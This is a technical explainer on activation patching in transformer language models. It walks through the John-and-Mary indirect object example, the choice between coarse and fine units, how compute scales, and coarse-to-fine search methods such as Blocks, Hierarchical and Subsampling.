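# Searching a language model from coarse to fine units with causal interventions, and what the search costs

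## Patching an activation and choosing the unit to patch

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs a model on one input and saves its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs the model on a slightly different input and overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts towards the first input's answer, the overwritten part carried information about the difference between the two inputs. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained models. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

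Anyone who patches activations has to choose a unit, meaning the part of the model that one intervention overwrites. It can be as large as the output of a whole layer or as small as a single number at a single word. Smaller units can locate an effect more precisely, but there are far more of them to test.

### Inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, each vector has 768 entries. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the last position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary.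 A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next.

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has 12 heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to compute a set of weights, called the attention pattern, which determines how much information comes from each position. The values carry the information to be moved. The head averages them using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

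If x is the residual stream entering an attention layer with heads h₁ to h₁₂, the layer's output is h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x), and the stream leaving the layer is x plus that sum. An MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

### One patch, step by step

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and leaves the model to name the recipient. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the recipient a higher logit than the giver 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, presumably counting an answer as correct only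 when the recipient's name has the highest logit of any token.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* provides a pair of prompts that we can use as a running example. The clean prompt, on which the behaviour of interest occurs, is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is the same except that Mary gives the bag, so the correct continuation is "John". The metric, a single number computed from the output, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" at the final position.

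1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The metric comes out positive.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The metric comes out negative.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen unit, replace the unit's value with the saved clean one, and let all later layers recompute from there.
4. Read the metric and express the change as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

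effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Values can fall outside that range, for instance below 0 when a patch makes the answer worse. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalises the same way. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, the software library Nanda wrote for this kind of work, gives figures for a nearly identical pair of prompts with "shops" in place of "store". The metric is 3.337 on the clean prompt and −3.202 on the corrupted one. A patch that brought it to 1.7 would score (1.7 + 3.202) / 6.539, or about 0.75.

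Unlike the probability of "Mary", the difference of two logits cancels the effect of model parts that raise the logits of names in general at this point in the sentence. Logits are also additive, while probabilities are not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting value.

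The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only breaks the computation can appear to restore part of it. If the patch leaves both names with equal logits, the metric is 0 and the formula gives 3.202 / 6.539, an apparent recovery of 49%. An analyst can catch this by also checking the two logits separately. A single pair of prompts can also give a skewed result. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which uses a sentence about a bottle of milk, the correct name leads by 4.276 when it is John but by only 2.738 when it is Mary. Nanda attributes part of this kind of imbalance to a fixed bias in the model towards "John", the more common name, and removes it by averaging over pairs in which the two prompts swap roles.

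To find where in the model the information is, the analyst repeats steps 3 and 4 for every unit of one kind. This is called a sweep. Each patch takes one forward pass (one run of the model on one prompt). TransformerLens sweeps the residual stream over all 12 layers and all 15 positions (the prompt's 14 tokens and a marker before them). In the early layers, the whole effect comes from patching at the second name, the giver. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final "to". Patching at any other position has almost no effect.

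Part of this result was guaranteed, because the giver is the only token that differs and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the positions before the giver hold identical activations in both runs. The sweep does show that the information moves to the final position within a narrow band of layers, without stopping at "gave", "the" or "bag".

Patching can only detect parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. With this pair, it will miss the parts that recognise John and Mary as names, or that the sentence calls for a recipient, because neither fact changes. Other corrupted prompts reveal other parts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing all three names with unrelated ones to find every relevant component. An easier way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the encoding of the key token. Zhang and Nanda compared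 noise with swapped tokens and found that the two methods identify different heads on this task. They recommend swaps, based on tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into states it would never reach on ordinary text.

### Patching in either direction

The procedure above copies clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour. An analyst can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, which tests whether the unit is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

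Their illustration uses logic gates. Suppose unit C produces the right output only if units A and B are both right. Patching a clean A into the corrupted run doesn't restore the output, because B is still wrong, so a sweep in this direction finds only C. Patching a corrupted A, B or C into the clean run breaks the output, so a sweep in that direction finds all three. Now suppose C needs only one of A and B. Patching a corrupted A into the clean run doesn't break the output, because B is still right. Patching a clean A or B into the corrupted run restores the output, so in this case the clean-into-corrupted sweep finds all three.

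Real models contain both arrangements. GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads, which copy the recipient's name to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all these heads at once with averages over other sentences, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. A search that tests only whether units are necessary can badly underestimate the importance of heads like these.

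The depth of the patched unit also affects the result. When an analyst restores a unit in a late layer, the saved value comes from a clean run, so it already includes the effects of the earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head alone does not, even though the circuit needs the head.

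Nanda notes that the two patching directions differ less on the John and Mary pair, because both prompts use the same mechanism with the names swapped. The directions are easier to tell apart with a corrupted prompt in which a third person gives the bag, since the model then has no repeated name to detect.

### The units, from coarse to fine

One unit is coarser than another if it contains it. In a transformer the containment runs as follows.

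| Unit | What a patch replaces | Finer units inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering a layer | The whole running sum at that depth | The token encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers |
| Attention layer | The layer's output | 12 heads |
| Attention head | The head's output | Query, key, value and output vectors |
| MLP layer | The layer's output | Neurons |
| Neuron | One number at each position | None |

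An analyst can overwrite any unit in the table at every position or at a single one, so "head 9 of layer 9" is a coarser unit than "head 9 of layer 9 at the final token". An analyst can also overwrite only some directions within a vector, called a subspace, and leave the others unchanged.

The first two rows both concern vectors of the same size, but patching them tests different things. The residual stream at the final "to" as it enters layer 9 holds everything the model has computed at that position so far. Replacing it tests whether the information about the giver has arrived there by this depth, and in the running example almost all of it has. The output of attention layer 8 at the same position is one of the terms summed to form that residual stream. Replacing it leaves the other terms corrupted, so the patch measures how much this layer contributed. Residual-stream patches in neighbouring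 layers tend to score alike because they share most of their terms, so layer patches are better for locating where something was added. When TransformerLens patches layer outputs, a few attention layers account for most of the effect, and the MLP layers matter little except for the first, which in GPT-2 small seems to work as an extension of the token encoding whatever the task.

Splitting an attention head into parts requires care because the parts depend on one another. The output depends on the values and the attention pattern, and the pattern depends on the queries and keys. Patching the output overrides all of them, while patching only the values changes what the head moves but not the positions it attends to. In the same tutorial, the effects of patching the pattern and patching the values summed to roughly the effect of patching the output, so for these heads the two parts contribute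 fairly independently.

### Starting coarse, and reasons to go finer

As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches, such as the residual stream, then moving to finer units, and only then testing which units affect which others. The reasons for this order are largely practical. A coarse sweep takes little compute and shows where to look, whereas GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers but 144 heads, and far more units at finer levels. They add that in large models it can help to use fast approximations, which estimate the effects of patches from gradients.

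A coarse map does not identify the mechanism, however. The residual-stream sweep shows that information about the giver reaches the final token around layers 7 and 8. Nanda observes that at least two mechanisms could explain this. The model might detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated and send that information to the final token, or it might send the name itself and make the comparison there. No residual-stream patch on this pair of prompts can distinguish these mechanisms.

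TransformerLens narrows the search by patching each head in turn, and finds three groups that matter (the notation 7.9 means head 9 of layer 7, counting from zero). Early heads such as 3.0 and 6.9 have their effect through their attention patterns. The middle heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 have theirs through their values, which means that they carry information between token positions. Late heads such as 9.9 again depend on their attention patterns. This matches the fuller account by Wang and colleagues, in which early heads detect the repeated name, middle heads bring that signal to the final token, and the signal alters the queries of the late heads so that they put less weight on "John" and copy "Mary". The signal holds both the repeated name and its position, and position has the stronger effect. To find this, the researchers had to separate queries from values and build more prompts that changed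 the name and its position independently.

Sweeping over heads is not enough by itself. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's output across all positions on 500 prompts and flagged heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference as the metric, they found three of the four middle heads but only one of the three name movers. An ordinary patch also affects every later unit, so we can't tell from a high score which of them passed the effect on. Wang and colleagues used path patching, in which the patched value reaches only a chosen target, and worked backwards from the logits. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a set of units proposed as sufficient for the behaviour. Counted only at the positions where they act, these heads make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. With every other head knocked out, the circuit kept 87% of the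 model's logit difference.

The MLP layers, which the circuit leaves out, are a reason to keep the coarse units as well. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them at once left the model unable to do the task.

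## How the number of units and the compute grow

In a sweep, the analyst runs the model once for each unit on each pair of prompts. Two extra passes per pair supply the saved activations and the unpatched values of the metric, but these hardly matter once there are more than a few dozen units. The cost is therefore roughly

passes = units × prompt pairs

compute = units × prompt pairs × cost of one forward pass

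The compute for a search grows in proportion to the number of prompt pairs. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 144 passes on one pair, and 72,000 on the 500 prompts that Zhang and Nanda used. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define a unit's importance as its average effect over a distribution of prompt pairs, and they note that this averaging can greatly increase the compute needed. Even their reduced version of the John and Mary task, with only six names, has 120 pairs.

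### Units at each level

Suppose a model has L layers, H heads per layer and W neurons per MLP layer, and the prompt has P tokens. In GPT-2 small, L and H are both 12 and W is 3,072, four times the width of the residual stream.

| Unit | Formula | GPT-2 small, 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | L | 12 |
| Layer at one position | L × P | 180 |
| Head | L × H | 144 |
| Head at one position | L × H × P | 2,160 |
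| Neuron | L × W | 36,864 |
| Neuron at one position | L × W × P | 552,960 |

The first two rows count one unit per layer, such as the residual stream entering it. Patching the attention and MLP outputs separately doubles both counts. Kramár and colleagues treat a head's query, key, value and output as four units, which would turn the 2,160 heads at single positions into 8,640 units. The table has no row for subspaces because a vector contains infinitely many of them, and finding a useful one usually takes training.

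Nanda estimates the compute assuming that each head works with vectors of 64 numbers and that W is four times the width of the residual stream, as in GPT-2. Such a model has 256 neurons for every head, whatever its size. Going from heads to neurons therefore always multiplies the compute by the same factor, while the compute needed to separate positions depends on the prompt.

Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024 still used in this kind of research, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 heads, or 15,360 heads at single positions on a 15-token prompt. On a 1,024-token prompt, a sweep over every layer at every position takes 32,768 passes, nearly as many as a sweep over every neuron in GPT-2 small. Kramár and colleagues see no computational problem in patching whole layers on short prompts, but they warn that patching every layer at every token of a long prompt may take too many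 passes. They count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt, or about 2.6 million neurons at each position.

Larger models also make each pass more expensive. By Nanda's estimate, the cost of a pass is proportional to L × M² × P, where M is the width of the residual stream, plus an attention term that grows with P² and matters mainly for long prompts. The number of heads at single positions is L × (M/64) × P. Multiplying the two gives the compute for one prompt pair:

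compute ∝ L² × M³ × P²

Doubling the prompt length increases the compute for this sweep by a factor of at least four, because there are twice as many units and each pass processes twice as many tokens. Doubling the depth increases the compute by a factor of four, and doubling the width increases it by a factor of eight.

An analyst with a hypothesis about where heads act can avoid much of this compute by patching only at those positions. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models examples of three-token patterns such as A-B-A and asked them to complete another. With ten examples, the prompt is 65 tokens long in Llama 3.1-8B, so patching every head at every position would take 66,560 passes per pair. Wessel patched heads only at the tokens that complete each example and at the final token. Patching at the final token alone takes 1,024 passes per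 pair, or 204,800 over the 200 pairs used for each condition. Restricting the positions makes the experiment practical on a single GPU, but it cannot reveal heads that act at other positions.

### Connections between units

An analyst can find out which units pass information to which others by using path patching on one connection (also called an edge) at a time.

Each unit reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so every unit has a connection from every earlier one (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). If U units run in sequence, there are U × (U − 1) / 2 connections, or about U² / 2. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not feed one another, which lowers the count only slightly. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for speech models by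 writing out each layer's input in terms of everything before it.

GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, but 32,491 connections, counting those from the token encoding and into the logits. Researchers usually give the query, key and value of each head separate incoming connections, as *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes, so the 12 heads of a layer have 36 inputs. Layer l, counting from zero, comes after 1 + 13l sources: the token encoding, plus 12 heads and one MLP layer for each earlier layer. Every source connects to all 36 inputs and to the layer's MLP, which also takes input from the 12 heads in the same layer. Over the whole model, this gives 31,320 connections into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits. If each neuron were its own unit, there would be 623 million connections between neurons alone.

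Published counts depend on what the researchers include. The same sum gives about 74,000 connections for Gemma 2-2B, a small open-weight Google model, but *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports over 79,000. Miller and colleagues found that their software and an earlier library give different totals for equivalent graphs.

Separating positions increases the number again. Most connections exist once at every position, so their number grows in proportion to P. Attention also links different positions, and the number of these links grows with P². In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds on one version of the John and Mary task and found an average of about 593,000 connections in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama 3 8B, which has the same numbers of layers and heads as Llama 3.1-8B. Llama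 has 6.8 times as many heads and MLP layers as GPT-2 small and 43 times as many connections, which is close to quadratic growth (6.8² ≈ 46).

Complete paths from input to output are even more numerous. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths over 12 layers, before separating queries, keys, values or positions. Miller and colleagues note that this exponential growth often makes it impractical to test a circuit path by path.

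### Heads that share keys and values

The counts so far assume that each head has its own query, key and value, as in GPT-2. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value at each position but keep separate queries. Sharing reduces the memory needed for keys and values during text generation. Wessel gives the dimensions of three such models, which let us count the separate vectors at each position.

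| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Keys per layer | Total heads | Total keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 26 | 8 | 4 | 208 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 36 | 32 | 8 | 1,152 | 288 |

Llama 3.1-8B has as many values as keys, so splitting its heads into queries, keys, values and outputs gives 2,560 separate vectors at each position, compared with 4,096 if every head had its own keys and values. There are still 1,024 head outputs, because each head computes its own attention pattern and weighted average.

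Four heads in Llama share each key, so a key is a coarser unit there than in GPT-2. Overwriting one changes the attention patterns of all four heads, and the resulting score does not show which of them mattered. TransformerLens copies the key and value weights for each head, so an analyst can patch the key for one head and leave it unchanged for the other three. This can show which head uses the information, but covering all the keys takes four times as many passes, and the patch creates a state that cannot occur in the original model, where all four heads get the same key. The four separate effects also may not add up to the effect of patching the shared key. Wessel avoided the problem by patching head outputs.

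Sharing keys and values between heads also reduces the number of connections. If each head has its own copy, each layer of Llama has 96 head inputs, and the model has about 1.59 million connections before positions are separated. If heads share them, each layer has 48 inputs and the model has about 0.81 million connections. Haklay and colleagues' figure of 25.7 million fits the larger count on a prompt of about 16 tokens, so they presumably counted each head's keys and values separately.

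### From passes to running time

The number of passes is a good measure of compute, but two searches with the same number of passes can take very different amounts of time. Miller and colleagues compared their implementation of ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and removes those with little effect, with the official one. Theirs was significantly faster on a two-layer model with half a million parameters. The official version's running time also depended heavily on how many connections the search kept, while theirs did not.

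Batching can save time. Patched runs are independent, so a GPU can process many copies of a prompt together, with a different unit overwritten in each. The number of passes stays the same, but a small model running on a single 15-token prompt leaves most of a modern GPU idle, so a batch of several dozen may take little longer than one run. Larger batches stop helping once the GPU is fully occupied or its memory is full.

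Memory can run out early because every copy in the batch needs its own activations, in addition to the saved ones. Saving every neuron's activations for Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt takes 5.4 GB (2.7 billion numbers at two bytes each). Searches over connections may have to keep every unit's output as a separate full-width vector, whereas an ordinary run needs only the running sum. For Llama 3.1-8B on a prompt of the same length, these vectors take about 8.9 GB.

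Published experiments have run into these limits on quite small models. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) reports using a batch size of 1 for GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, on 48 GB and 80 GB GPUs, because patching needs so much memory. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, circuit discovery on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needed four 48 GB GPUs. Saving one layer's activations at a time uses less memory but requires repeating the clean run.

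Starting each run at the patched layer also reduces compute. As Nanda notes, a patch leaves everything before its layer unchanged. An analyst who has stored the residual stream entering each layer can therefore skip the earlier layers. If the units are spread evenly over GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the average run recomputes 6.5 layers, or 54% of the model.

A patch at one position also cannot affect earlier positions, so their keys and values can be saved and reused. On a 15-token prompt, a patch then requires recomputing 8 positions on average. Together, the two shortcuts reduce the arithmetic to about 29% of a full pass. The time saved may be smaller, because runs that start at different layers are harder to batch. Even a fourfold saving is small compared with the 256-fold increase in the number of units from heads to neurons.

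We can convert passes into GPU time using timings from *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026). On an NVIDIA L40S GPU, a gradient method took 0.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 small and 3.1 seconds on Pythia-2.8B, an open research model with 2.8 billion parameters. The method uses two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the method takes roughly as long as four forward passes. That suggests 0.1 seconds per forward pass for GPT-2 small and 0.8 seconds for Pythia-2.8B. The next table uses 0.1 seconds and assumes no batching or restarting.

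| Sweep of GPT-2 small | Passes per pair | Time for 1 pair | Time for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 1.2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Layers at single positions | 180 | 18 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Heads | 144 | 14 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Heads at single positions | 2,160 | 3.6 minutes | 6 hours |
| Connections, all positions together | 32,491 | 54 minutes | 3.8 days |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 1 hour | 4.3 days |
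| Neurons at single positions | 552,960 | 15 hours | 64 days |

These times are probably too long, since the timings include the work of scoring every component. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about 18,000 seconds, or five hours, to find a circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 large on an NVIDIA A100, using two forward passes per connection. By the method above, GPT-2 large, with 36 layers of 20 heads, has about 811,000 connections. If ACDC tested all of them, each pass took about 11 milliseconds, although the model is several times larger than GPT-2 small. By this rough check, the times in the table could be about ten times too long, but the last row would still take a week of GPU time. For Chinchilla, 2.7 billion passes at 0.1 seconds each would take more than eight years for one prompt pair, and a model of that size would need longer for each pass.

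Running time has affected which units researchers choose. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), ACDC can split heads into queries, keys and values, but its developers worked mainly with whole heads and MLP layers so that their searches would finish in a reasonable time. In *Query Circuits*, gradient methods, which score all the connections at once, needed less than 10 seconds on the prompt that took ACDC five hours.

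## Splitting only the units that score high

Most of the passes in an exhaustive sweep go to units with almost no effect. An analyst can avoid many of these passes by patching large units first and splitting only the ones that have a large effect. Nanda mentions that activation patching can save compute this way, by patching each head at all positions together and then splitting only the important heads by position. The same approach works for splitting layers into heads.

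### The search as an algorithm

1. Patch every coarse unit of one kind, such as every head at all positions.
2. Rank the units by the absolute size of their effects, so that units that push the model away from the right answer also count.
3. Split the highest-ranked units into finer ones and patch each of these.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the finer units. Stop when they are as small as the question requires, when none of them has a large effect, or when the compute budget runs out.

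If the first sweep covers n units and the analyst splits k of them into b parts each, the search takes n + k × b passes per prompt pair. Each further round adds k × b passes, with its own k and b.

In GPT-2 small, patching each head at all positions at once takes 144 passes. Splitting the top 10 heads over the 15 positions of the running example takes another 150, for a total of 294, compared with 2,160 for patching every head at each position separately. The total falls to 210 if the search starts with the 12 attention layers, splits the top four into 48 heads and then splits the top 10 heads by position. But the extra round adds another step at which something important could be discarded.

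The saving is smaller for neurons, because each MLP layer splits directly into 3,072 of them. Patching the 12 MLP layers and splitting the top three takes 12 + 3 × 3,072 = 9,228 passes, a quarter of the 36,864 for a full sweep. If ten layers seem worth splitting, the total is 30,732, so the coarse round saves little. The proportional saving is larger for neurons at single positions. An analyst could split the top three layers by position, then split the best five of those 45 units into neurons. This takes 15,417 passes, more than 99% of them for the last split, compared with 552,960 for a full sweep.

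### Order, thresholds and stopping rules

The order of the splits affects the number of passes. If the same number of units survive the first split either way, making the larger split first takes fewer passes, because the analyst makes the first split once and repeats the second for every survivor. Splitting by position first, with 10 surviving positions, would take 15 + 10 × 144 = 1,455 passes, compared with 294 when splitting by position second. If only two positions survive, as the residual-stream sweep of the John and Mary prompts suggests, splitting by position first takes 303.

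In some searches the order also changes the result. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, tested a method that starts with the whole model, patches components layer by layer, and permanently removes each one whose patch does little harm. Each decision depends on what the search has already removed, so an early mistake can leave it with a poor solution. The resulting circuits were larger than those from the paper's own method, and two of them gave incorrect results on new data. The stepwise search above avoids part of this problem by patching each unit in an otherwise normal run, so the order within a sweep doesn't matter.

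The analyst also has to decide how many units to split. Splitting a fixed number, such as the top 10, makes the amount of computation predictable. A threshold on the effect adapts to the task, but one threshold rarely suits every level. An attention layer's effect of 0.24 may come from 12 heads with effects of 0.02 each, and a threshold of 0.1 would keep the layer but then reject all of its heads. A threshold based on the spread of the scores, like the two standard deviations that Zhang and Nanda used, adjusts to the level but rises when a few units have very large effects.

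*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) combines several filters. A first screening selects 50 heads for activation patching. The next stage keeps the top 20 by combined necessity and sufficiency, provided that disabling the head harms the retrieval task more than it harms three matched control tasks. Only heads that pass a further check of this kind go on to the neuron-level experiments. As a cross-check, the paper also uses a greedy search, which builds a set by repeatedly adding whichever head causes the largest further drop in performance. The search stops when a new head adds less than 5% of the first head's drop, or after 10 heads.

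When units are ranked by their separate effects, the top ones may duplicate one another. A greedy search can avoid this. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing a set of heads on two datasets about gender bias. In every model and at every set size tested, the heads with the largest separate effects had less effect as a group than those a gradient-based joint search chose. The greedy search did about as well as the joint search, but it takes more passes than a single ranking because it tests all the remaining heads again after each choice. Choosing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way takes 1,395 passes.

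### Grouping units at random

Transformers have no natural unit between an MLP layer and a neuron, but an analyst can create one. Kramár and colleagues describe a method called Blocks, which assigns units to groups at random, regardless of where they are in the model. The analyst patches each block as a whole and ranks the blocks by absolute effect. The analyst then patches individual units, starting with those in the highest-ranked block and working down the ranking until the budget runs out.

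Suppose k of N units are important and each block holds B units. In the ideal case, every block with an important unit scores higher than every block without one. Patching the blocks takes N/B passes. In the worst case, the important units all fall in different blocks, so the analyst has to test the B units in each of k blocks.

passes = N/B + kB

Larger blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative −N/B² + k to zero gives

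B = √(N/k), with a total of 2√(Nk) passes

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. If 16 of them are important, the best block size is √2,304 = 48. The search then takes 768 passes for the blocks and 768 for the neurons, or 1,536 in total, which is 24 times fewer than a full sweep. The next table applies the formula to this block size and to the five sizes that Kramár and colleagues tried.

| Block size | Passes for blocks | Passes for neurons | Total |
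|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,432 | 32 | 18,464 |
| 6 | 6,144 | 96 | 6,240 |
| 20 | 1,844 | 320 | 2,164 |
| 48 | 768 | 768 | 1,536 |
| 60 | 615 | 960 | 1,575 |
| 250 | 148 | 4,000 | 4,148 |

The total changes slowly near the minimum, which helps because nobody knows k in advance. If 100 neurons turn out to matter instead of 16, blocks of 48 take at most 5,568 passes, compared with 3,840 for the best block size for 100 neurons.

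The formula also shows why splitting by layer works badly for neurons: an MLP layer is a block of 3,072, far above the best size. Even if all 16 important neurons were in one layer, finding the layer and then testing each of its neurons would take 3,084 passes, twice as many as with random blocks. In that case, finding the layer first and then searching it with random blocks of 14 neurons would take about 456 passes.

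### Blocks within blocks

Kramár and colleagues also describe a method called Hierarchical, which places small blocks inside larger ones. It patches the largest blocks first. After patching a block, it splits it and adds the parts to a queue, with the block's score as their priority. It always patches the part with the highest priority next. A part can never have a higher priority than the blocks that contain it. This limit reduces delays when a GPU processes many blocks in one batch, since a batch also includes blocks that are not at the front of the queue.

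Both methods keep every block. Low-scoring blocks go to the end of the list, and the search reaches them if the budget is large enough. A misleadingly low block score therefore delays the discovery of a unit, whereas a threshold would remove the unit from the search.

The simplest version splits every block in half. If one unit among N is important, the search has log₂ N levels with two patches at each, so it takes about 32 passes for 36,864 neurons. Splitting each block into B parts takes about B × log N / log B passes. This is smallest at B = e ≈ 2.72, and the best whole number is 3, which Kramár and colleagues used. Splitting into three takes only about 5% fewer passes than halving.

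With 16 important neurons, halving takes at most 414 passes. The first four levels have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 blocks, and each of the last 16 may contain one important neuron. Each of these blocks holds 2,304 neurons, so the analyst needs 12 more levels of 32 patches to reduce them to single neurons. If effects added up exactly, the analyst could patch only one half of each block and subtract to find the other half's effect, which would reduce the total to 207.

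Halving's large advantage over blocks of 48 in these figures depends on the assumption that an important neuron stands out in a block of any size. Suppose each unimportant neuron has a random effect, positive or negative, with a typical size of 0.001. The sum of n such effects typically has a size of 0.001 × √n, which is about 0.007 for a block of 48 and 0.14 for half of the model's neurons. A neuron with an effect of 0.05 is therefore easy to detect in a block of 48, but its effect is smaller than the noise in the first halving. Large blocks are also more likely to contain important units whose effects cancel, which the next section covers.

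### The additivity assumption

The methods above depend on how the effect of a group relates to the effects of its members. Kramár and colleagues assume additivity, meaning that patching a group changes the metric by approximately the sum of its members' separate effects. Blocks and Hierarchical can still work with some departure from additivity, because they use block scores only to decide what to patch next. However, a block with an important unit must still score higher than most of the others.

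Effects fail to add up for two common reasons. The first is that one unit may act through another. In the John and Mary example, the middle heads work by changing the queries of the late heads. If a block contains heads of both kinds, patching it overwrites the late heads' outputs directly, so the middle heads can no longer influence them. The block's effect is then smaller than the sum of the heads' separate effects.

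The second reason is redundancy, as when other heads took over from the name movers. A group that contains both the main units and their backups has a larger effect than the sum of its units' separate effects. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which a backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect. Patching the main head alone would show only about 30% of its contribution, and patching the idle backup alone would show little or nothing.

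Heads in the same layer cannot act through one another, but they can still be redundant. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment on four heads in a model's first layer. With all heads intact, the model's accuracy on a test task was 0.843. Replacing the four heads' outputs with zeros one at a time reduced accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, a total of 0.366. Zeroing all four together reduced it by 0.692, nearly twice as much. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer had almost no effect.

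Some of that gap may come from the metric. Accuracy changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, so several small losses can together change the answer even if none does alone. The logit difference also reflects losses too small to change the answer.

One form of halving does not need additivity. It applies if the model answers correctly when no neurons are corrupted and incorrectly when all of them are. If the neurons are listed in any order and the first n are corrupted, then at some value of n, corrupting one more neuron changes the answer from right to wrong. A binary search finds such a point among 36,864 neurons in at most 16 passes. However, the neuron it finds makes the answer wrong when all those before it in the list are already corrupted, and another order may lead to a different neuron.

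### Patching random subsets

In Blocks, each unit belongs to one group, so its ranking depends on which other units happen to be in it. Kramár and colleagues' third method, Subsampling, draws a new random group for each pass. Each unit enters the group with probability p, independently of the others. After many passes, the analyst estimates the effect of unit u as

estimate(u) = mean effect of groups with u − mean effect of groups without u

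The other units appear equally often in both kinds of group, apart from chance differences, so if effects are additive, their contributions cancel and the estimate is correct on average.

The result changes if units interact. Suppose that patching units u and v together adds an extra amount σ(u, v) to the sum of their separate effects, and that there are no interactions among three or more units. When u is in a group, each other unit is also there with probability p, so on average

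estimate(u) = true effect of u + p × (sum of σ(u, v) over all other units v)

For example, suppose a head has an effect of 0.10 and interacts with 20 others by 0.05 each, so the interactions sum to 1. With p = 0.03, the estimate averages 0.13, but with p = 0.5 it averages 0.60. Kramár and colleagues used values of 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger ones consistently did worse. A small p also makes each unit's estimate noisier, because fewer groups contain that unit. With p = 0.01, each unit appears in only about 100 of 10,000 groups.

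Subsampling's main advantage is that each pass can use a different prompt pair. With 100 pairs, Blocks would need 76,800 passes just to patch all 768 blocks on every pair. Subsampling averages over the pairs and the groups at the same time. When ordinary patching takes too many passes and gradients may be unreliable, as in layer sweeps over long prompts, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend Blocks for a single pair and Subsampling for a distribution of pairs. For heads and neurons, they found gradient estimates more efficient than either. They also use random subsets to put an upper bound on the effects of units that a gradient estimate missed.

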